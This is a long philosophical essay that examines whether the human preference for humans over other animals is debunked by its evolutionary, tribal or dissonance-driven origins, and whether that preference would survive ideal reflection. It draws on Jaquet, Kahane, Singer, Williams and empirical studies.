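One of Jaquet's reasons for distrusting moral beliefs that come from tribalism is that tribalism evolved. People who favored their own tribe left more descendants, whether or not its members really mattered more. If tribalism has led anyone to a true moral belief, it was by luck, just as it was by luck that Paul the Octopus "predicted" soccer results at the 2010 World Cup. Jaquet adds that it makes no difference whether tribalism is an adaptation or a by-product. Kahane agrees about evolved dispositions in general, and thinks a more random origin would be worse, because it would be even more like flipping a coin.

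Some philosophers reply that natural selection tracks moral truth indirectly. They argue that survival is good and that selection led us to believe this, so selection gave us a true belief. The common objection is that this argument assumes one of the beliefs in dispute, that survival is good. Creatures that evolved to value survival would find the argument convincing even if survival had no value.

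Jaquet's other reason is that tribalism has produced many false beliefs, above all racist ones. This should appeal even to people who think evolution does track moral truth. In one study, applicants with typically white names received 50 percent more invitations to interviews than equally qualified applicants with typically black names. An analysis of twelve seasons of professional basketball found that black and white referees were each more likely to call fouls on players of the other race. These are mistakes of fact, but some people also believe that the interests of other races matter less. Jaquet thinks tribalism explains this belief too, and uses the correlation between speciesism and other prejudices to support the idea that they have a common origin.

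The record is strong evidence against trusting tribalism about race. Extending it to species assumes that the two cases are alike, which defenders of human priority deny. Jaquet can't count speciesist beliefs among tribalism's errors without assuming what the argument is meant to support. Still, someone who admits that favoring their own group has misled people about race, nation and religion needs some reason to think that it doesn't also mislead them about species.

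It also matters whether tribalism has produced any true moral beliefs. Jaquet says it is unclear whether there are many. One candidate is the belief that people owe more to their compatriots than to foreigners. Jaquet writes in a 2023 chapter that this belief might be correct because citizens share political relationships. If tribalism also produced this belief, it may have produced some true moral beliefs as well as false ones.

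### A belief that makes meat easier to eat

Jaquet's 2019 article makes the debunking argument that best fits a learned origin. Children learn to rank humans first in societies that eat animals, and the ranking makes people in those societies more comfortable with eating animals. *Cognitive dissonance* is the discomfort people feel when their behavior conflicts with their beliefs. Meat-eaters who think it wrong to harm animals unnecessarily can get rid of this discomfort by giving up meat or by deciding that animals matter less.

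Experiments suggest that people do adjust their beliefs this way. In one that Jaquet describes, people who had eaten dried beef judged the moral status of animals to be lower than people who had eaten dried nuts did. In another, people saw a picture of a sheep or a cow and were told that it would be either moved to another paddock or killed and sold as meat. Those who expected it to be killed thought it had less of a mind.

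Jaquet and the philosopher Florian Cova ran three online studies to test whether dissonance affects speciesist belief itself. Participants first reported how often they ate meat. Some then read a text that gave ethical reasons against eating it, while the others read a text that didn't, which in one study was the health case for vegetarianism. Everyone then rated statements such as "We should always elevate human interests over the interests of animals" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree).

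In all three studies, meat-eaters who had read the ethical material were more speciesist than those who had not. Some may have resented being lectured, since one text ended by telling everyone to go vegetarian. But another study compared a description of how livestock live and suffer with one of growing grain, and found the same effect, which resentment is less likely to explain.

Reading the ethical material shifted meat-eaters' average scores by only a few tenths of a point. In *Why Do We Believe Humans Matter More than Other Animals?* (Hill and Bertrand, 2020), meat-eaters who read it averaged between 3.8 and 4.2, while those in the comparison groups averaged between 3.6 and 3.8. The 81 vegetarians averaged about 2, more than a point and a half below the meat-eaters.

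Jaquet thinks dissonance explains the larger gap too, because meat-eaters in the comparison groups also feel it every day. This is possible, but many vegetarians probably gave up meat because they already thought animals mattered, in which case the belief explains the diet. Among some 1,500 meat-eaters, those who ate meat more often tended to be more speciesist, but the correlation was only 0.17, so how often they ate it accounts for about 3 percent of the variation in their speciesism scores.

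Jaquet has better evidence that convenience can come first. In a study by the psychologists Jared Piazza and Steve Loughnan, people who learned that tapirs are intelligent gave them a higher moral status. People who learned the same about pigs did not, although they agreed in the abstract that intelligence matters. This difference is hard to explain except by the fact that they eat pigs. Jaquet also notes that many people object to cockfights but not to eating chicken.

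### Is it the main cause?

One of Hopster's two criticisms in *The Speciesism Debate* (2019) is that Jaquet's findings don't show that eating meat is the *principal* reason people put humans first. It may be one reason among several, and its weight is hard to estimate.

The other criticism concerns what Jaquet measured. The 2019 article counts people as speciesist if they think that humans differ from other animals in some way that matters morally. Hopster points out that this makes nearly everyone a speciesist, including Singer, who thinks that death can be a greater loss to a being that is aware of its own future. The criticism also applies to some of the questionnaire. A person could agree that human interests should take priority over conflicting animal interests because they think humans usually have more at stake. The statement that animals shouldn't have the same rights as humans "with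 comparable mental capacities" comes closer to measuring a species discount.

Hill and Bertrand propose that people are already speciesist and that dissonance makes them more so. They imagine a survey in the United States before the Civil War in which slave owners agreed with racist statements, and agreed more strongly after reading moral arguments against slavery, while other white people mildly disagreed with the statements. Nobody would conclude that owning slaves was the main cause of racism, since white people who owned no slaves were still somewhat racist.

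Vegetarians may likewise still be somewhat speciesist, since someone who denies that humans should *always* come first may think that they often should. People also rank dogs below humans, although most of them have never eaten a dog. Hill and Bertrand's explanation fits the results at least as well as Jaquet's, and it better explains how people rank dogs.

If they are right, something besides dissonance also supports the preference, and a debunker has to discredit that as well. Jaquet's later argument about tribalism would do this. Jaquet combines the two with a piece of arithmetic. Let *C*₁ be a person's confidence that humans matter more, on a scale from 0 to 1. If dissonance contributes *C*₂ of it and tribalism contributes *C*₃, the most confidence the person could justify is

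*C*₁ − (*C*₂ + *C*₃)

If someone is 0.9 confident, and 0.2 of that comes from dissonance and 0.3 from tribalism, subtracting both leaves 0.4. Jaquet thinks the real figure is probably also below 0.5, but nobody has measured any of these quantities.

The sum also works only if the two influences are independent. Suppose tribalism and dissonance could each raise a person's confidence from 0.4 to 0.9 on its own. Removing just one would then change nothing, so the formula would subtract 0 for each and wrongly leave the person at 0.9. If the increase required both, removing either would eliminate the whole 0.5. The formula would subtract 0.5 twice and give an impossible confidence of −0.1.

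A person can be almost certain that humans matter more while thinking that they matter only slightly more, so confidence doesn't measure the size of the species discount. Dissonance might have little effect on whether people discount animals' interests but a large effect on how much. We can't tell from the studies, because they measured how strongly people agreed, not how many pigs they would trade for a person.

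### Could dissonance lead people to the truth?

Discomfort might also prompt a meat-eater to examine the question carefully and conclude, for good reasons, that animals matter less. Jaquet grants that this could happen but doubts that it usually does, because the same discomfort leads people to believe that meat is necessary for health and that cows have little mental life. Nobody reaches those beliefs by weighing the evidence well, so it would be surprising if people reached the moral belief that way. This seems fair as a general presumption, but it can't settle the matter for a particular person who has thought hard about it.

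Defenders of the preference might have independent arguments. Carl Cohen argues that humans count for more because they belong to a kind whose typical members are persons. Singer, in *Why Speciesism is Wrong* (2016), notes that natural law philosophers commonly defend a similar view. Jaquet replies that few people would find this principle attractive if it didn't support what they already believe about humans. If so, the principle can't justify that belief, because the belief is the principle's only support. But Jaquet has to show this for each argument, and some defenses start from the family instead.

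### Would the argument discredit love of family?

Parents think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and natural selection very probably helped shape that belief. If a moral belief is unjustified whenever selection shaped it, this one is too. Most people would rather reject this debunking argument than give up the belief.

Jaquet gives two answers. The first is that tribalism isn't responsible for these beliefs, since other evolved mechanisms explain loyalty to family and friends. This defends parents against the objection that tribalism has a bad record, but not against the objection that selection ignores moral truth, which applies equally to kin selection. Jaquet's second answer is to accept this and say that beliefs about special duties to family and friends might be unjustified too.

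In the 2023 chapter, Jaquet offers a better defense of favoring one's children. Jaquet suggests that people have special duties to their relatives mainly because of personal relationships, which would suffer if they treated one another as strangers. A daughter whose father cared no more for her than for any other child would lose something important. But people would still belong to the same species if everyone gave a pig's pain the same weight as a human's. So there may be a good reason to favor one's family that doesn't apply to one's species.

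It is less clear that Jaquet can use this defense. The idea that close relationships create duties is also an intuition, and evolution probably helped shape it. To use the defense, Jaquet has to allow that a moral belief with an evolutionary explanation can still be justified if people later find good reasons for it. Defenders of human priority could then look for such reasons too.

### Would it discredit sympathy for animals?

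Critics of speciesism rely on moral beliefs of their own, chiefly that suffering is bad no matter who suffers. Singer thinks this belief is less likely than most to be discredited by its origin. *Ethics and Intuitions* (Singer 2005) explains that selection favored care for relatives and for those who return favors, and argues that caring about people just for being human would have given our ancestors no advantage. Early humans competed mostly with one another rather than with other species, and selection between whole species is too slow and rare to have much effect. Evolution gives even less reason to expect concern for every creature that can suffer, so Singer attributes impartial concern to reason.

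Kahane responds with the example of a man who feels he must count all the blades of grass in his backyard. Someone tells him that his backyard isn't special, so if he counts any grass, he ought to count all the grass in the world. The advice is consistent, but if counting grass is pointless, counting more of it is no better. In the same way, if an evolutionary origin discredits our concern for those close to us, we can't justify that concern by using reason to extend it to everyone.

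The belief that pain is bad has an even more obvious evolutionary explanation, because animals that didn't mind pain would soon have died of their injuries. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and impartiality*, uses this to pose a dilemma for Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek. If evolution discredits favoritism, it also discredits the belief that suffering is bad, leaving nothing to be impartial about. If they can defend the belief about suffering, their argument against favoritism fails too.

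Singer's defense of impartial concern could also support favoring humans over other animals. If selection didn't favor caring about human beings as such, the evolutionary argument doesn't discredit a belief in the equal worth of all humans any more than it discredits Singer's own view. A person who cares about every human on Earth but discounts every pig already cares far more widely than selection favored. Singer would have to argue that this person stopped reasoning too soon. He may be right, but that objection doesn't depend on where the belief came from.

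Jaquet replies that the evidence against moral thinking in general is much weaker than the evidence against tribalism. Many philosophers doubt that humans evolved a special moral sense. Morality may instead be one use of a general ability to reason, which evolved to find truths. Jaquet borrows an analogy from the philosopher Michael Huemer. Our ancestors evolved eyes because it was useful to see things on Earth, and those eyes could also see stars, though seeing stars gained them nothing. Intelligence that evolved for other purposes may likewise let us grasp moral truths.

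A critic could also argue that people disagree so much about morality that many of their moral beliefs must be false, like many tribal beliefs. Jaquet answers that we notice the disagreements and forget how much people agree on. Philosophers also disagree roughly as much in other fields, such as metaphysics, without concluding that all thinking there is worthless.

These are good replies to the claim that *every* moral belief is unjustified. They are less help against Kahane, who needs only the belief that pain is bad, and that belief seems to come more from feeling pain than from abstract reasoning. Jaquet could say that we know pain is bad directly, by feeling it. This is plausible, but then some beliefs with obvious evolutionary explanations are well founded, and the fact that tribalism evolved is, on its own, only a weak reason to distrust the beliefs it produces.

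The dissonance argument largely avoids this problem. Caring about cows makes beef less comfortable to eat, so meat-eaters who care about them don't do so for comfort. But Hill and Bertrand suggest that people who have put effort into helping animals, such as vegetarians, may exaggerate how much animals matter to feel more secure in their commitment. Anyone who uses motives to discredit meat-eaters has to check vegetarians' motives too.

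### Kagan and Hopster on intuition

Kagan (2016), in *What's wrong with speciesism?*, denies that Singer has shown speciesism to be a mere prejudice. Singer says that we must give equal weight to like interests, but a speciesist can reply that it matters *whose* interests they are. Singer may call that a bare intuition, but Kagan thinks that only intuition supports Singer's own line between beings that can feel and things that can't. If Singer may rely on intuition, the speciesist may too, and speciesism is then "no more a mere prejudice than sentientism", the view that the ability to feel is what counts.

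Hopster gives two answers. The first is that the principle of equal consideration fits other values that people hold firmly, such as fairness and non-discrimination, while the idea that pain matters more if a human feels it has less of this support. The second is that this idea resembles the idea that pain matters more if a white man feels it, and Kagan doesn't explain why a racist couldn't defend that in the same way. Kagan thinks there is a difference, because racists typically rely on false factual claims. But a racist who dropped those claims and kept the intuition would still be wrong, so this difference can't be what matters most.

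Hopster's other answer is that not all intuitions are equally reliable. Speciesist intuitions benefit those who have them, whether or not they are true, which makes them a promising target for debunking. An intuition that we should care about chickens doesn't benefit most people who have it. Hopster calls the evidence preliminary. Even so, this is a fair answer to Kagan, whose argument requires the two intuitions to be equally trustworthy.

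The comparison between the two lines is also weaker than Kagan suggests. *Speciesism & Sentientism* points out that some nonhumans clearly have interests, but it isn't clear that anything without consciousness does. A speciesist gives less weight to a pig's interest in avoiding pain, while someone who ignores a stone probably isn't discounting anything, since a stone doesn't seem to have interests.

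*Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement* concedes that many philosophers find Kagan's reasoning deeply unsatisfactory, but defends the same conclusion with a different argument. The conclusion is modest, since a person can hold a view without prejudice and still be mistaken.

### If there are no moral facts to track

Debunking arguments assume that there is a moral truth for our beliefs to get right or wrong. Kahane calls this assumption *objectivism*, and many philosophers call it moral realism, the view that some things matter regardless of anyone's attitudes. Others think that values come from our attitudes. On their view, saying that humans matter more expresses what one cares about most deeply. They think there is no independent fact for that attitude to match, so natural selection cannot have led it away from the truth.

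Kahane thinks debunkers have overlooked how much depends on whether objectivism, the view that moral facts are independent of our attitudes, is true. A philosopher who switched from an attitude-based view to objectivism might have to give up a belief about how to treat animals without having learned anything about animals. The philosopher Sharon Street uses the evolutionary argument *against* objectivism. If there were independent moral facts, she argues, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for natural selection to have led us to them, so we should conclude that values depend on our attitudes. Anyone who accepts her reasoning can keep a preference for humans however it evolved.

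Part of the debunker's case holds even if there are no moral facts. Meat-eaters who think that cows have hardly any mental life are wrong about cows, and an attitude that depends on that mistake loses its basis when they correct it. People also have attitudes about their own attitudes. Someone who wants to be fair might be dismayed to learn that their opinion of pigs depends on what they eat, and disown it. But someone else could learn the same thing and not care, and if there are no moral facts, they wouldn't be making a mistake.

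Jaquet's point about racism can also be made without moral facts. The claim that tribalism has produced many false beliefs becomes the claim that it has produced many attitudes that people later rejected on reflection. That gives a person who still holds a tribal attitude some reason to reconsider it. The point that selection operates regardless of moral truth can't be restated this way, because it assumes that moral facts exist.

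### Which origin is more damaging

People have often assumed that natural beliefs are more trustworthy than learned ones. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought we should have more confidence in a belief if we formed it before anyone could have taught it to us. That made sense if God had designed the human mind, but natural selection doesn't guarantee that evolved beliefs are trustworthy. Debunkers today are more likely to make the opposite mistake and treat evolved beliefs as suspect but not learned ones.

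A learned belief is only as good as its source. Suppose a boy believes that smoking is harmless because his father told him so. This is reasonable of him, since children have to trust their parents about most things. But if his father believed it because he couldn't bear to quit, the boy's belief is no better founded than his father's, and passing it on to his own children doesn't improve it. A child who learns from meat-eating adults that pigs don't matter much may be in the same position, because the belief may exist only because it suited somebody, even though the child has no motive to deceive anyone.

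Historical debunking arguments try to discredit a moral belief by tracing it to its historical origins. Nietzsche claimed that Judeo-Christian morality grew out of the resentment of the weak toward the strong. Singer has suggested that people may hold their views on abortion and euthanasia because Christianity dominated their society for two thousand years. Kahane calls such histories sketchy speculation at best, but says the same kind of doubt applies to most evolutionary explanations of particular moral beliefs.

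The possible origins of favoritism toward humans differ in how much reason they give us to distrust it, and in how many other beliefs we would have to distrust for the same reason.

| Possible origin | Why someone might distrust it | What else would lose support |
|---|---|---|
| Care for relatives that extends to other humans | Selection favored it whether or not it was right | Special duties to one's own children |
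| Tribalism | Selection favored it, and it has often misled people | Loyalty to nation, race or religion |
| Cooperation among those who could bargain | It left out anyone too weak to retaliate | Perhaps fairness and promise-keeping |
| Comfort for people who eat animals | People tend to believe what suits them | Other excuses for harming animals |
| Religious teaching | The religion may be false | Other moral teachings from the same source |

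Of these origins, the comfort that the preference gives meat-eaters would discredit it most, if that turned out to be the main one. Nearly everyone already accepts that wishful thinking is a bad way to form beliefs, so the argument doesn't depend on a disputed theory about evolution and moral truth. The argument also leaves intact the belief that suffering is bad, which critics of speciesism need. Kin selection would discredit the preference much less, because few people will agree to distrust a belief on grounds that apply equally to loving their children. Tribalism falls somewhere between, and how much it would discredit the preference depends mostly on how closely species resembles race.

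The argument would be strongest if the preference came from dissonance, but the evidence for that origin is the weakest, since nobody has shown that dissonance accounts for more than a small part of the preference. People could also learn the preference for reasons other than convenience. If adults had taught children to put humans first because earlier generations had examined the question honestly and found good reasons, teaching would pass on those reasons as it passes on astronomy. The history of the belief doesn't look much like that. If Keith Thomas is right, Descartes's doctrine about animals caught on partly because it was convenient.

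The preference may also have more than one origin. If Wilks and Caviola's mixed account is right, a debunker would need separate arguments against the weak tendency that children start with and against what their society adds to it. The added part would be easier to discredit if people acquire it to feel better about eating animals. It is also the larger part, judging by the difference between children and adults in the rescue experiments.

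## Whether the preference would survive ideal reflection

Whether people should give up a preference is a separate question from whether they would. A man might agree that his preference for humans has nothing to do with moral truth and still put humans first, just as a smoker can accept that smoking is harmful and keep smoking. He might also drop a preference that no debunking argument undermines, because he can't forget something he saw in a slaughterhouse. To predict what he would do, we need to know what information he is given and which parts of his character stay fixed while he reflects.

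### What counts as ideal reflection

Philosophers have described idealization in several ways, and these can give different results for the same person. Suppose Nora eats pork most days and values people far more than pigs.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed testing desires by what he called cognitive psychotherapy. Nora would vividly and repeatedly picture the relevant facts when they bear on what she is about to do, such as the pig's confinement as she reaches for the bacon. Nobody could preach to her or shame her, because Brandt wanted only facts and logic to influence the outcome. He counted a desire as rational if it survived this process and irrational if it faded. Oddly, this means that if Nora's parents taught her contempt for pigs so early that no fact could dislodge it, her contempt would count as rational.

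Peter Railton imagined an adviser instead. In his 1986 example, a traveler named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not realizing that he is dehydrated and that milk would be hard to digest. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. Railton used the idea to define what is good for a person, but we can also ask such an adviser about values. Nora's adviser would be Nora with full information and no errors in her reasoning, and we would ask what she wants the actual Nora to care about. The adviser might tell Nora to ignore a feeling that the adviser still has.

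In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith put more emphasis on coherence. A fully rational Nora would have all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and would have adjusted her desires until they fitted together under principles she could defend. If she hates cruelty to dogs but accepts it for pigs, she has to find a difference between them or change one of these attitudes. Smith expected all fully rational people to reach the same conclusions, which Brandt's procedure does not guarantee.

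Critics worry that none of these theories determines a single result. Suppose Nora reads a memoir by a farmer who is fond of his pigs and kills them anyway, and she then spends a week at an animal sanctuary. If she had gone to the sanctuary first, the memoir might have disgusted her. Her values might therefore depend on the order, even though she ends up with the same information. Facts also don't determine how much weight she should give a strong intuition when it conflicts with a simple principle.

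We could let Nora choose how to reflect, but she may have no settled view about it. Asking how she would choose to reflect after ideal reflection would be circular. Having full information would also require a mind so much larger than hers that she might wonder why its opinion of pigs should count as her own.

Defenders of idealization can accept some variation in where reflection leads. If nearly every sensible way of reflecting left Nora's *w*, the weight she gives a pig's interest, between 0.3 and 0.5, we would know a good deal about her values without having a single answer. The variation would be a much bigger problem if half of them led to 0.1 and half to 1. Nobody can carry out the full procedure, so people try to predict its result from the preference's origin.

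### Four predictions from the preference's origin

People draw opposite conclusions from the same origin.

| Origin | Why reflection might leave the preference in place | Why reflection might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved | It runs too deep to change | People would recognize it as a bias |
| Learned | It has become part of who they are | It is shallow, and facts would dislodge it |

*Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs* (Cofnas, 2020) offers some support for the prediction that an evolved preference would last. Cofnas thinks norms are less stable if they frustrate many people's evolved impulses, because people resist them. But Cofnas also thinks there are few limits in theory to the norms a society could impose, and some evolved traits are flexible, like the armor of water fleas.

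An impulse also differs from a moral belief. Cofnas discusses the popular theory that the taboo on incest comes from an evolved aversion to sex with people one grew up with. The taboo differs from that aversion because it concerns siblings rather than childhood companions, and it applies to everyone's behavior rather than only one's own. Natural selection could similarly have given Nora an urge to help a crying human without giving her the belief that a pig's pain matters less.

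Reflection might then remove the belief and leave the urge. Many passengers know that flying is safe and board the plane despite still feeling afraid. To predict that Nora would keep putting humans first, we have to assume that she would endorse the urge as well as feel it. Theories of idealization differ on how to treat such an urge. A desire passes Brandt's test just by surviving reflection, while Railton's adviser could tell Nora to overrule the urge.

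*The Expanding Circle* (Singer, 1981) argues that a biological explanation often debunks "the lofty status of what seemed a self-evident moral law". On this view, Nora would stop trusting the preference once she learned why her ancestors favored their own kind. But Singer also warns that such explanations "threaten to discredit too much". If they discredit every moral principle equally, people still have to decide what to do, and they might as well keep the principles they had.

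A mother who learns about Hamilton's rule doesn't usually love her son any less. So the prediction is right only if Nora sees an evolved origin as a reason to disown this preference in particular. She might if she came to think of the preference as tribalism and was already ashamed of what tribalism has led people to do to one another.

One prediction is that people would drop their preference for humans on reflection because they learned it from others. Brandt thought that some desires people pick up from others would fade, because nobody would form them from experience of the thing itself. A boy who looks down on plumbers because his parents do might change his mind after working with one. Nora's low opinion of pigs might change too if she spent time with them. But most people also learned from others that slavery is wrong, and they keep that belief when they realize this because they can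 find good reasons for it. The prediction therefore assumes that Nora would look for other reasons to put humans first and find none that satisfied her.

A learned belief can be hard to give up if much else depends on it. *Slandering Speciesism*, a symposium paper, argues that the Golden Rule is incomplete until people know which "others" it covers, and that they have to fill the gap with a group they belong to. It argues that the most basic such group is their species, since it explains more about them than their race or tribe does. The paper treats this identity as part of what people are rather than something they were taught, but a learned identity could be just as central. If so, someone seeking coherence, as Smith requires, would have to change many other beliefs to give it up.

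Identifying as human doesn't commit anyone to a large species discount, though. *Slandering Speciesism* defends the claim that being human is enough for full moral standing, but leaves open how much other animals matter. People also sometimes abandon identities that once seemed essential, such as the religion they were raised in. This prediction assumes that Nora would want to remain someone who ranks pigs low, not just someone who stands by other humans.

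We therefore can't predict what Nora would do from the origin of her preference alone. We also need to know how she would react to learning it. To study this, researchers could tell some participants that the preference evolved and others that they absorbed it from a society that eats animals, give both groups several weeks to think, and then have them choose again between humans and equally intelligent monkeys. Comparing their choices with those of people who had heard neither explanation would show whether either explanation makes a difference.

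### Williams: a loyalty that people can endorse

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that people could examine their preference for humans and reasonably keep it. In *The Human Prejudice*, a lecture published after his death, he argues that humans unsurprisingly matter more *to us*, and that putting them first doesn't require believing that they have cosmic importance, since nothing does. He adds that critics who care about self-awareness or rationality instead of species are in the same position, because those qualities have no cosmic importance either.

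Williams also distinguishes the preference for humans from racism by how people defend it. When racists had to justify themselves, they made false claims about the intelligence and character of black people. People who hear that there are humans in a burning building, however, send help without first asking what those humans can do. Idealization would correct the racist's factual errors and so take away his stated reasons, but the rescuers have no such errors to correct. If Williams is right, the preference for humans should survive better information.

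The preference for humans would also be among the things that people reason *from*. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, explains that Williams thought a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from their existing motivations could lead them to do it. These motivations include desires, loyalties and emotional habits, and imagination can change them. So Nora could start from her loyalty to humans without having to justify it from a neutral standpoint. But if she also feels sorry for pigs, she starts from that too, and Williams's theory doesn't settle which should take priority.

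Williams was suspicious of neutral standpoints. Some utilitarians imagine an ideal observer who knows about all the suffering in the world and cares about it all equally. Williams said that this would be "an unendurable nightmare", and that anyone who experienced it even briefly and acted on it would destroy the planet to make the suffering stop.

Singer and the philosopher Julian Savulescu object that an ideal observer would take in all the happiness too. Grau replies that the happiness might be little consolation, and compares Alyosha in *The Brothers Karamazov*, who refuses to create a happy world if that requires torturing one child. Grau has a point, because Brandt's procedure also asks people to picture facts vividly, and past some point this might overwhelm them rather than improve their judgment. But to decide whether to eat pork, Nora would need to imagine only the lives of a few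 pigs. Williams's objection is therefore much stronger against an observer who takes in all suffering and happiness at once than against ordinary reflection about animals.

At the end of the lecture, Williams imagines that wise and kind aliens arrive and offer to govern us. They have learned that societies are more peaceful without too much loyalty to one's own species, so they will painlessly remove our prejudices along with some of our culture. Some humans would collaborate and others would resist in the name of humanity. Williams thinks we would understand the resisters at once because we already have the idea of loyalty to our species, though we never need to mention it, since no other animal can argue with us. He then imagines that the aliens conclude that things will never improve here until we are gone, and asks, "Which side are you on?"

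Most people would surely resist being wiped out, and many would resist losing their culture. But someone could join the resistance and still think that an alien's headache matters as much as a human's, just as people can defend their country without believing that foreigners feel less pain or that their pain counts for less. The story makes it plausible that loyalty to humanity would survive reflection, but not that a large discount on other species' interests would.

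Williams's remarks on animals are compatible with a small preference for humans. He thought people have good reasons to extend their sympathies to animals, and that opponents of speciesism often have a point about particular policies. Grau finds the arguments against factory farming "utterly convincing" and still holds that being human can matter morally, without trying to say how much. Someone who agreed with Grau might set *w* at 0.9.

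Savulescu offers another test of what people are loyal to when they favor humans. He imagines us discovering that half of the people we know are made of silicon instead of carbon. He thinks we would hardly mind, and concludes that membership in a biological species can't be what matters to us. Grau agrees that we wouldn't mind, but concludes that people's everyday idea of a human being was never about chemistry or genes. If Grau is right, learning more biology would do little to change people's loyalty to humanity. The example also fits the coalition account better than any version of the kin account that depends on actual ancestry.

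### Singer: reasoning that wears the preference away

Singer agrees that concern for others began with relatives and allies, but thinks reasoning can extend that concern far beyond them. He compares reasoning to stepping onto an escalator that "leads upward and out of sight". For example, early humans counted to keep track of things, without knowing that counting would lead to square roots and calculus. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes once opened a copy of Euclid at a theorem he was sure was false, and followed the proofs back until he had to accept it.

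Singer tells a story about nuts to show how this could happen in ethics. A woman says that she may take nuts other people have gathered, but that nobody may take hers. When the others ask why, "Because it benefits me" won't persuade them, so she has to offer a reason that anyone in the group could accept. A warrior might say that good fighters deserve more. He may be thinking only of himself, but this reason commits him to giving other good fighters more as well, and to taking less when his own strength fails. Once people have to give reasons of this kind, someone can ask why the reasons apply only within the tribe, and later why they apply only to humans.

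Singer wrote that reason "can master our genes". He thought the growing concern for animals around 1980 marked "the first stirrings of a momentous new stage in our moral thinking". Equal consideration for animals seemed bizarre to many people, but perhaps no more bizarre than equal consideration for black people had seemed three centuries earlier.

This argument has a gap at its last step. In the story about the nuts, people widen their principles because someone asks them for a reason and can refuse to cooperate if the answer isn't good enough. Foreigners, slaves and women could make such demands, even though others often ignored them, but pigs can't. Williams likewise observes that oppressed human groups eventually speak for themselves but other animals never will. Some humans do speak for pigs, but meat-eaters can ignore these advocates more safely than a rebellion.

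A person reflecting under ideal conditions could ask herself why a pig's pain counts for less, so she might not need anyone else to object. She might then answer that every creature may put its own species first. That principle is impartial like the warrior's, because it gives chimpanzees the same permission. Most participants in the *Humans first* experiments thought that a chimpanzee should rescue chimpanzees first. To rule the principle out, Singer needs a further one, that similar interests deserve equal weight no matter who is weighing them. Singer finds this compelling, but Williams would have called it another attempt to see things from nobody's point of view.

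Philosophers who have written about speciesism come closer than most people to ideal reflection. They know the facts about factory farms and the main theories about where the preference comes from, yet after decades of argument they still disagree about whether species itself matters. They are a biased sample, since people may take up the subject because they already feel strongly about it. Even so, their disagreement is evidence that careful thinkers would not all reach the same conclusion. They agree more about how people should treat animals than about whether humans come first, since several defenders of human priority accept that we should treat animals much better.

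### What happens when people try to reason

*Liking but Devaluing Animals* (Caviola and Capraro, 2020) found that American participants encouraged to rely on reason favored humans over animals more than those encouraged to rely on emotion. If reasoning wears the preference away, we might expect the opposite. The first group was told that many people believe reason leads to good decisions. Participants then chose between humans and animals, or between dogs and other animals. The three main studies included 660, 508 and 435 people.

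| Choice | Relying on reason | Relying on emotion |
|---|---|---|
| *Whom to save (1 to 7, where 7 is definitely the first)* | | |
| A human or a very intelligent chimpanzee | 6.42 | 5.97 |
| A dog or a pig | 5.23 | 6.15 |
| *Dollars out of 100 given to the first* | | |
| Humans or animals | 72.86 | 55.20 |
| Dogs or pigs | 63.31 | 74.36 |
| *Saving, helping and donating combined (1 to 7)* | | |
| Humans or chimpanzees, elephants and pigs | 6.17 | 5.70 |
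| Dogs or chimpanzees, elephants and pigs | 4.29 | 5.16 |

People who relied on reason favored humans more and dogs less. Caviola and Capraro propose that this is because people prioritize those they like when they follow their feelings, and those they think deserve it when they deliberate. In the donation study, participants liked humans and animals about equally but thought humans should matter considerably more. They liked dogs far more than pigs but thought dogs should matter only slightly more.

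The result for dogs and pigs is what Singer would expect. People who reflect notice that they can't justify treating the two very differently, but they evidently think putting humans first is justified.

If the preference came mainly from a gut reaction to human faces or to one's own group, following emotion should have strengthened it. It looked more like a principle that people apply when they think, which fits the cultural account better. But the evidence is limited, because an evolved tendency could also lead people to adopt such principles. The emotions probably also included a good deal of sympathy, and Caviola and Capraro point out that rats, spiders or hyenas might arouse disgust or anger instead.

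This kind of deliberation has little in common with ideal reflection. In the first two studies, Caviola and Capraro paid participants $0.18, in line with the American minimum wage, so the task probably took about a minute and a half. Participants learned nothing new about pigs and didn't have to answer any objections. Some may have given the answer they thought a reasonable person would give. But in a supplementary study, even without instructions, people who said they had thought deliberatively were more speciesist than those who said they had relied on emotion, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

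A minute of deliberation probably shows which principles people already hold, whereas ideal reflection would let them revise those principles. Hopster suggests that we would have some reason to doubt speciesist intuitions if they are quick reactions and opposing intuitions appear only after sustained reflection. Caviola and Capraro's results don't fit the idea that speciesist intuitions are quick reactions, and nobody in their studies reflected for long enough to test whether opposing intuitions would appear.

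The results show that pausing to think isn't enough to weaken the preference. Caviola and Capraro suggest that moral arguments might weaken it even though deliberation alone doesn't. Jaquet's studies are discouraging, since ethical arguments against eating meat made meat-eaters slightly *more* speciesist. But those participants probably expected to keep eating meat. Someone reflecting under ideal conditions might find it easier to be honest if she could suppose she would never have to change her diet.

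### A worked example

People could give up one part of the preference and keep another. Suppose Nora gives a pig's interest a tenth of the weight she gives a comparable human interest, so her *w* is 0.1 and her overall discount is 90 percent. Suppose also that this weight is the product of three factors. These numbers are invented.

capacity × membership × convenience = 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1

Nora halves the weight of the pig's interest because she thinks pigs have simpler minds. She multiplies it by 0.4 because pigs aren't human, and halves it again because she likes pork and would rather not feel guilty. Only the 0.4 factor, which is for species membership, is speciesism in the strict sense. Removing a factor means setting it to 1.

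| What reflection removes | Nora's *w* | Overall discount | Pigs that equal one human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 90% | 10 |
| Capacity | 0.2 | 80% | 5 |
| Membership | 0.25 | 75% | 4 |
| Convenience | 0.2 | 80% | 5 |
| Capacity and convenience | 0.4 | 60% | 2.5 |
| Membership and convenience | 0.5 | 50% | 2 |
| All three | 1 | 0% | 1 |

The kin and coalition accounts mainly concern the membership factor, which Williams defends as loyalty. That factor is therefore the most likely to survive if Nora endorses her attachment to other humans. If she instead rejects the attachment as a form of tribalism, her *w* rises to 0.25 even if she changes nothing else.

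The cultural account is most relevant to convenience, because Nora grew up among people who had an interest in thinking little of pigs. The part of the cooperation account about what people lose by caring for animals is also relevant. Convenience should be the easiest factor to remove, since few people would want their opinion of a pig to depend on how it tastes. Culture could also have shaped the membership factor. If so, part of the preference might survive reflection even though it was learned, because Nora identifies with it.

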